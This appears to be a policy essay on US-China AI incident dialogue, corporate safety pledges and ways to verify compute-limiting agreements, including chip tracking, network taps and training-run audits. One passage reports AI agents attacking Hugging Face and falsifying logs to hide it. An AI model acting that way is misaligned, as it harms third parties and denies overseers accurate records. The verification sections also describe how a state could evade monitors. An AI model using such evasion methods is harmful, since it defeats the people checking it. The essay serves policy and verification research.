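In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Regular contact does not guarantee communication in a crisis, however. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

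On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day he told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent's account of the meeting focused on human involvement in military decisions and did not list incidents for the channel or name its operator.

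Suppose an AI agent from country B breaks into a hospital's computers in country A, and B sends no warning. The hospital will probably notice the damage, and investigators may trace it to B. Country A can then ask B why it gave no warning. If the agent instead escapes its controls inside a laboratory in B and harms nobody abroad, country A may never hear of it unless an employee or journalist reveals it.

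A missing warning does not prove that B hid anything, because B's government may not have known. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The US government therefore could not have relied on OpenAI for a prompt warning. VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so investigators could not assume the logs were accurate.

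Triolo answers that both countries first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. If B's law gave companies three days to report, the dated report would show when B's government learned of the break-in. B could still withhold the report from A, but both its officials and the company's staff would have to keep quiet.

Even a late warning could help prevent an accident from looking like an attack. But A would have to believe the warning, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. B's explanation would be more convincing if it came with technical records that A could compare with its own. Sharing those records might expose B's systems, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

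### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for them, even if competitors kept going. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe, in which it said it might loosen the restrictions. The company could also change the promise later by rewriting its policy.

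Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy warned that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

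Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest competitor and needs six months to develop adequate safeguards. If it pauses alone, it ends up three months behind a company that may be less careful. If it is instead nine months ahead, it can pause and still lead by three. Under the new policy, Anthropic is expected to hold back in the second case but not the first.

The obvious reply is that the pledge was valuable because it applied in the first case. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without giving up much, and might have done so anyway, so its promise to pause adds little. Two companies that are level could both follow such a policy and still train models that both consider dangerous. In Time, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a different concern, that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without any single moment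 setting off an alarm.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would not have stopped the others. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors and made the promise anyway, so other firms and governments had reason to expect the pledge to hold even when pausing was difficult. Its withdrawal gives them less reason to believe the next unilateral promise, from Anthropic or anyone else.

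Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, so outsiders would have struggled to detect a breach of the old pledge, though they could easily see the company drop it because both versions were published. No regulator could make Anthropic keep the pledge, and competitors had promised nothing in return. It lasted less than two and a half years. A single company's decision cannot show how states would behave, but it fits Hobbes's argument that whoever fulfills an agreement first has no assurance that the others will follow.

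### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

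Journalists and investors can find out whether a company has appointed an auditor and formed a committee, but the auditor's findings matter more. An auditor who may inspect any training run and publish the results could produce useful evidence. Outsiders would learn very little if the auditor saw only selected documents and reported privately to the board. In financial auditing, the law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion and punishes those that falsify their accounts. Breaching the AI accord would not be illegal, even if a company ignored its auditor's warning.

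The accord is still easier to check than a general promise to develop AI responsibly. It also gives employees and directors specific commitments to cite if managers ignore the accord. But it covers only American companies, so it gives the US government no assurance about Chinese developers. It also offers China no assurance beyond what the American companies choose to disclose.

### Calls for restraint that others can check

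On 28 July 2026, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow down together, but unlike Anthropic's old pledge, the letter did not commit any company to stop.

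Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of what such tools might let a developer prove: that a group of chips only runs finished models and trains no new ones, that a model in use is the same one that passed certain safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each claim is much narrower than a promise to develop AI safely, and a breach could leave technical evidence. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It describes most of the necessary systems as pilots or research projects. One of these, at the start-up Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat the equipment and publish its findings, including the failures.

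In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. This promise is far easier to make alone than a promise to pause, because a company can admit evaluators without losing its lead. The second and third steps need competitors to slow down too, and each competitor would want evidence that the others had done so.

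Amodei thought the United States and China would have to cooperate, but he also wrote that the United States should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Both governments at first reacted badly to calls for a slowdown. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Both governments later became more willing to talk, although Bessent still insisted after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead".

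Verification could address the fear that the other side would secretly keep going. But China would still have reason to object to a slowdown that both sides honored if it preserved an American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. To win China's agreement, the United States might have to make a concession, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its troops from Austria.

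## Counting chips and checking large training runs

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would need something it could count in the other country. Most proposals focus on compute. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but a laboratory can easily copy or hide these because they are information. Chips are physical and expensive, so they are much harder to hide.

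Few firms can make the best AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms' factories could record most new AI chips before they reached buyers. China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking, so this concentration may not last.

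The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that states can verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

### How many chips a large run needs

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed for ten million seconds, or about 116 days, it delivers

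10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need 25,000 such chips for 116 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would need 250 for the same period. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 116 days | Power | What outsiders could see |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 250 | 0.25 MW | Almost nothing unusual |
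| 10^25 FLOP | 2,500 | 2.5 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or large office |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25,000 | 25 MW | A recognisable data centre |
| 10^27 FLOP | 250,000 | 250 MW | A very large data centre that would be hard to hide |

Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

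In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. This is thin evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it suggests that outsiders could find the site of the 10^26 run and would probably miss the site of the 10^24 run. This conclusion assumes that nobody has disguised the site. Satellites also cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

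A developer could also use fewer chips for a longer time. A 10^26 run spread over a full year needs only about 7,900 chips and 8 MW, slightly below the size that the program could recognise. Newer chips that do more work per watt would reduce the power further.

### Declaring chips and sites

The least intrusive commitment is for each state to list its AI data centres and the number of chips in each, much as the United States and Russia listed their missile bases under New START. Inspectors from the other state or an international agency would then visit and count the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could start immediately because it requires access but no new technology. Security cameras could show whether anyone removed chips between visits.

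Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, as with the sealed containers discussed earlier. At a site with 25,000 chips, 1 per cent is 250, just enough for the 10^24 run.

Other governments could compare the declared total with sales records. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could trace another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. The large data centres Epoch has catalogued hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, so declarations would add a lot of information about where chips are.

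Suppose sales records suggest that state B bought a million chips, but B declares only 900,000. The other 100,000 could run four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Some of those chips may have broken or been resold, so state A would ask for an explanation before accusing B of cheating.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

A declaration soon goes out of date unless states also track new chips. Under this commitment, manufacturers would give each chip a unique identity and record its first buyer, and owners would report every later transfer until they destroyed the chip. Inspectors could check the records at the factories and at the data centres. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips in the relevant advanced range, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Many of these factories are in Taiwan or South Korea, so an agreement between the United States and China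 would need help from other governments.

Customs records already help to trace shipments. A worldwide registry would need more engineering and a good deal of cooperation, but no scientific breakthrough.

Some chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Tokyo receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Tokyo and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays.

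*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would spare owners an inspection and reveal only the chip's approximate location. But if B extracted the secret key, another device could respond in the chip's place. A chip that was switched off or disconnected could not respond, so inspectors might still have to look for it.

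### Notifying large runs

States could also promise to announce any training run above an agreed size. Developers would calculate the size and report it to their own government, which would tell the others. Like the missile-launch notices discussed earlier, these announcements would not limit anything by themselves, but they would give other governments time to ask questions.

The European Union already has a domestic version. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered American developers to report large training runs and owners of large clusters to report their clusters. The order covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Donald Trump revoked the order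 in January 2025.

Both governments relied on what companies told them, and neither set up an independent technical check. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, keep billing records that could serve as one, showing how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. The software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work.

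A customer could also split a run among several companies. Training the open language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a customer could in theory present as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. A regulator would notice only if the companies shared their records or reported them to the same office.

### Staying under a threshold

An agreement can use a compute threshold to limit the size of training runs, rather than only require that they be announced. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute. The limits range from 10^24 FLOP, in a draft treaty from MIRI, to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the lowest limit would take 250 chips running for 116 days, and reaching the highest would take 250,000 chips running for the same time.

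To check such a limit, monitors can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, monitors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Suppose B has declared a site with 50,000 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, they deliver 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. The share of this work that monitors must explain depends on the limit:

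| Prohibited size of run | Most that can remain unexplained | Share monitors must explain |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^26 FLOP | 50% | 50% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 95% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If ten such sites could work together, their unexplained time would add up, and monitors would have to explain 95 per cent of the sites' total time even to enforce the 10^26 limit. B might also run its chips at more than 40 per cent of full speed, and so do more computation in each unexplained hour than A expected. Monitors therefore need a good estimate of the highest share of full speed that a cluster can reach.

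An alternative is to make large runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses more doubt about this approach, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips.

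Chips could in principle count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers built them to find faults, and a hostile owner could probably tamper with them. Nobody has yet built a meter secure enough for a treaty.

### Proving what a declared run did

The most intrusive commitment is to prove that a run used the declared code and data and produced the declared model. An agreement would need this proof if, for example, it banned certain training data or required each new model to pass a safety test.

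Yonadav Shavit proposed one method for checking large training runs in 2023. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records the data used since the previous copy. It also hands over a hash of each copy, so that it cannot change the copy later without being detected. Auditors choose some stretches of training at random and repeat them on a cluster that both sides trust. If the records are accurate, each repeated stretch should end close to the next saved copy.

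Suppose B records a 10^26 run in 1,000 stretches and has falsified a tenth of them. If auditors repeat 30 stretches and always recognise a false one, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would need 3 per cent of the original compute, or 750 chips for 116 days. If B recorded 10,000 shorter stretches, the same 30 checks would need 75 chips for the same period, but B would have to store ten times as many copies.

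No one has developed a way to check a training run by repeating part of it that is both efficient and provably secure. A dishonest developer might design code or data that passes the check while hiding something else. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas on chips, could verify some of the work, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* they are not yet ready to cover the hundreds or thousands of chips in a large run.

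### Six layers of evidence

No single method covers everything a compute agreement would need to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides the task into four checks. Monitors must confirm that declared work happened as described, confirm that it complied with the rules, account for the rest of the computing time at known data centres, and look for hidden data centres.

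The paper describes six layers of evidence, each of which is meant to support all four checks:

1. Security features inside AI chips would keep records of what the chips did.
2. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that monitors could compare them with the declared work.
3. Sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use. Trusted computers would repeat some of the declared work and check that the total matched the measurements.
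4. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward employees who reported violations.
5. Inspectors would interview employees and look for contradictions.
6. Intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

The first layer could leave the smallest margin of error, but A would have to trust the firms that made the chips. Operators could add some versions of the second and third layers to existing data centres. The last three need little new technology, and governments have used them for decades, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

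If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six fully independent layers would together have an 88 per cent chance. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share weak points. The taps and the sensors may both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a spy who compromised it could defeat both. A small, loyal team could keep a secret from both whistleblower programmes and interviewers. If the six layers were equivalent to only three independent ones, the combined chance would be 66 per cent.

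Baker and colleagues identify a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but do not claim to have solved them. They think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the other layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### The Oxford design

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem difficult. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI, and that a treaty must cover those secret uses too. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal, but could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. Their five-year estimate, mentioned earlier, applies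 to those rules.

Their design works as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in B's data centres and then monitor it continuously.
2. While the chips work, trusted equipment produces hashes of the code, models and data.
3. B sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and run tests on them. A can keep its tests secret from B.
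5. Only the results leave the neutral data centre.

The hashes could come from confidential-computing features already in some leading chips, or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

They think adding new features to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. But they say much is still unknown about how long installing network equipment at scale would take. The shorter estimate is therefore more believable for a first set of devices than for every large data centre in two rival countries.

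### Adding monitors to existing data centres

MIRI's Naci Cankaya goes further in avoiding new chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper of June 2026, he proposes to do the checking inside B's own data centre, so that confidential data never leave the building. Using cable taps like those described earlier, the system would log and check B's work in six steps:

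1. The taps send A only hashes of the traffic. B receives the same hashes and recomputes them to make sure the taps are not leaking anything else.
2. B stores the traffic and keeps a list of what it contained, such as an answer to a customer. It also records the model, the type of chip, the software, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together.
3. A selects some of the hashes at random and asks B to account for them.
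4. B feeds the matching traffic and records into three small, isolated clusters in its building. B trusts one, A trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation. It also checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example by using an approved model.
6. The clusters compare their conclusions and release a brief result to both sides only if they agree.

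B fails the check outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides begin the kind of step-by-step investigation described earlier.

Repeating the work of a large model requires powerful chips, which A may not trust either. Each cluster would therefore have a small, simple device that gives a powerful chip the inputs but not the answer B has claimed. The device would then compare the chip's answer with B's. A corrupted chip could not simply copy B's answer, because it would not have access to it.

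A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, focuses on how much information could leave a cluster unnoticed. If a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data almost perfectly, B can smuggle out little information about the results of secret work. To check this, A could repeat the computation inside an enclosure B controls, B could repeat it inside one A controls, or B could provide a zero-knowledge proof.

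In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's connections to the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost. MIRI's paper sets a target for the whole system of less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It also lists installation within weeks or months as a design requirement. Engineers still have to test the complete system and work out how to install and power its parts securely.

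Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring inference (using a finished model to answer requests). For inference, taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips, since each group can handle requests by itself. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample this internal traffic, and engineers are still testing whether they can do so fast enough. The system might still expose secret training at a site meant only for inference, because B could not explain its traffic as answers from an approved model.

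### What random checks can rule out

MIRI's paper estimates what zero-knowledge proofs could do in place of the three clusters. In its example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and another 100 chips produce proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen answers. If every proof succeeded, A could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers broke the rules. The estimate uses a fairly small model. For a model a hundred times larger, B would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

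This would be much better evidence against secret training than against forbidden uses. A 0.028 per cent share of the fleet's computing is the work of 56 chips, which could deliver only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 116 days. But the same share of 17 billion answers is nearly five million. Someone planning a cyberattack might need only a few thousand answers, and random checks would probably miss them all.

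### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table groups most of these mechanisms by the commitment they would help to verify, and combines the two lowest ratings.

| Commitment | Ready now | Needs engineering | Needs research or is speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | On-site inspections; rough power monitoring | Power monitoring that can identify AI work | |
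| Tracking new chips | Analysis of trade data; export controls | A chip registry; location checks by software | Tamper-resistant location hardware |
| Notifying large runs | Cloud companies' records; reporting rules; software that recognises training at cooperative sites | Identity checks on customers; recognition software that resists deception | |
| Staying under a threshold | Refusal of service by cloud companies | Limits on connections between groups of chips | Secure meters, connection limits and enforceable licences built into chips |
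| Proving what a run did | | Attestation by existing commercial chips | Proof of training; attestation secure against a hostile state |

Most of the tools that are ready show where chips are or rely on companies to report honestly. The paper finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as secure meters and proof of training, are among the least developed. Even a "ready" tool may not work against a government that wants to defeat it. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, which may not include the best work of companies and intelligence agencies.

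*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about chips that monitors already know about. It considers existing methods good enough to track new chips and control known data centres, and expects the search for hidden ones to fail first. It is optimistic partly because inspectors could have a data centre's power cut if they couldn't tell what it was doing. That would prevent a forbidden run but also stop all the permitted work. A government might accept this for one suspicious site but not for most of its AI industry.

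### Inspectors, new chips and time

All of these designs need people. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. *How to Catch a GPU* also proposes starting with continuous access for inspectors. MIRI's paper proposes automating as much as possible, because a large site handles far more work than people could review, but its design still needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections to protect the equipment. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but Baker and colleagues think a fully developed programme for gathering such evidence could.

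The papers disagree more about new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats secure meters inside chips as the foundation for every compute threshold. It cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. MIRI's paper advises researchers not to spend much effort on chips that two rival states could both trust. It notes that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope could hardly reveal it. Specialists in nuclear verification also tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

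*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a chip need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Even a powerful state could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one without being noticed. This approach works well against tampering by the owner, but not against a secret flaw added at the factory, which the paper considers the more serious threat from states. MIRI's caution therefore seems justified for an agreement between the United States and China, in which each would suspect chips made by the other's suppliers. Secure meters could still help a government regulate its own companies.

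A middle option is a sealed processor that sits beside an existing AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the developers of a similar idea, who warn that making such a device physically secure could take several years.

Some of the disagreement about time arises because the estimates cover different things. Several months might be enough to build the first network devices, while Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years is for a system that checks what large data centres compute. States that wanted to start sooner could declare their chips and admit inspectors now, then add a registry and better monitoring as these became available.

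How much detail monitors need depends on the rule. MIRI's paper argues that they must be able to identify every computation, since a total in FLOP doesn't show which model ran or what it did. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, would rather start with rough signs of training as an early warning. At the site with 50,000 chips, rough signs might be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because monitors would have to explain only half of the chips' work. Rough signs would not be enough for a limit of 10^24 FLOP or a ban on particular uses.

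## What compute monitoring cannot establish

Even if monitors could account for every chip at every declared site, they would not know whether state B had chips elsewhere. They also would not know whether B's researchers had learned to do more with the same compute, or whether B had gained a dangerous capability without a large training run.

### Undeclared chips

The best evidence on uncounted chips comes from smuggling into China, where the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Its 90 per cent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 25,000 H100s about 116 days, so 660,000 would be enough for 26 such runs at once.

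Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that figure for false allegations, shipments that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both rest on guesses about unseen trade. Epoch AI thinks between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips may have come to light.

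Other figures vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, perhaps 1.5 million chips, has reached China. SemiAnalysis has not published its full method. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases show diversion of less than half of one per cent, but court cases cover only what prosecutors have found. Figures from a single case can also be misleading. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that in the largest case an intermediary bought servers worth $2.5 billion, while prosecutors specifically describe the diversion to China of about $510 million worth.

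China's government could list its smuggled chips when it joined an agreement, but estimates of their number vary so widely that the list would be hard to check. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, that would fit Epoch AI's low estimate. If the high estimate were correct, the list would be missing 1.3 million chips, enough for 52 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Supply records can narrow the range. The American non-profit C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 suspicious shipments worth only $13.4 million. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap between the two countries' records suggests large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show where the servers are now.

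Inspections have also failed to stop chip smuggling. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that manufacturers often leave the checks to local sales staff, who have a reason to keep selling. American prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors with dummy servers. Treaty inspectors would have better incentives, but they would still have to test equipment as well as count it.

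Satellites and power data work best on large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as the smallest of these. Getting electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, and the records do not cover power generated off the grid.

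Employees and suppliers might reveal a site that satellites miss. Data centres need cooling technicians and many specialised parts, so Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could help expose hidden ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, expects whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign such a treaty only if many people already feared AI. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

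*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state tries to conceal its sites, monitors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but it could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic about detecting secret training spread over many places. It says such an operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret if monitors combined several methods, but nobody has tested that claim against a government.

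Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the stock of hidden chips from growing, so searching for hidden chips would matter most when the agreement began. The old chips would gradually fail and fall behind newer ones, but in the meantime better algorithms could make them more useful.

### When a threshold stops working

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer can achieve with 10^26 FLOP what once took 9 × 10^26. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 over those two years to keep capability at its original level.

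Several estimates support a rate of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22-fold, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 6.8, based on the falling price of running openly available models that score equally well on a science test. Another estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for training halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

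Some estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and found a median improvement of about tenfold a year. Individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^26 FLOP can match after two years | Limit that would keep capability steady | H100s needed to reach that limit in 116 days |
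|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threefold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 |
| Tenfold | 10^28 | 10^24 | 250 |

Small projects may benefit less from algorithmic progress than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. It also attributes most of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute to a single change in model design, so progress may come in bursts. But a run of 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than one of 10^24, and the 20-fold figure may not hold for the runs a treaty would limit.

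Lowering the threshold would make monitoring much more intrusive. The smallest sites that satellites have reliably found hold about 10,000 H100s, which deliver 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. A threshold that began at 10^26 would drop below that amount after ten months if it fell threefold a year, or after five if it fell tenfold. Monitors would then have to examine thousands more buildings, many of them belonging to universities and ordinary companies, and account for nearly all the computing at large sites instead of about half. MIRI's draft treaty would already require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Monitoring each extra site could expose commercial or military secrets, so a government might accept the first threshold but refuse the one needed two years later.

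### Capability without a large run

A trained model can often do better if it uses more compute to answer each question. Suppose a model proves a difficult theorem in 1 per cent of attempts, and a program can check each proof. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct proof, without any further training. The gain is smaller for tasks where good answers are hard to recognise, so how much training the extra compute can replace depends on the task.

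Developers can also improve a finished model with additional training, which takes far less compute than building a new one. MIRI's draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training, a tenth of its limit for new models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with little compute. A ban on large runs still helps, because a small model can copy only from a larger one that already exists. Monitors could also check how finished models are used on declared chips, but that requires much more access than measuring the size of training runs.

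These shortcuts make breakout time hard to estimate. Inspectors can calculate how soon a country could make enough uranium for a bomb from its stockpile and centrifuges. For AI, they can calculate how soon a cluster could perform 10^26 operations, but not what the resulting model could do. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes it difficult to decide how often to inspect.

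One proposal is to build chips with a secure processor that would block forbidden computations. At sites with such chips, inspectors would worry less about arriving too late to stop one. The processors would not prevent forbidden computations on older chips in a hidden building.

Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a secret project would need 300 days to match the best model allowed under a pause. If the project's computing power grew at that rate and the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, the same project started a year later would need 40 days. Monitors who discovered it on day 30 would have 270 days to respond in the first case and ten in the second.

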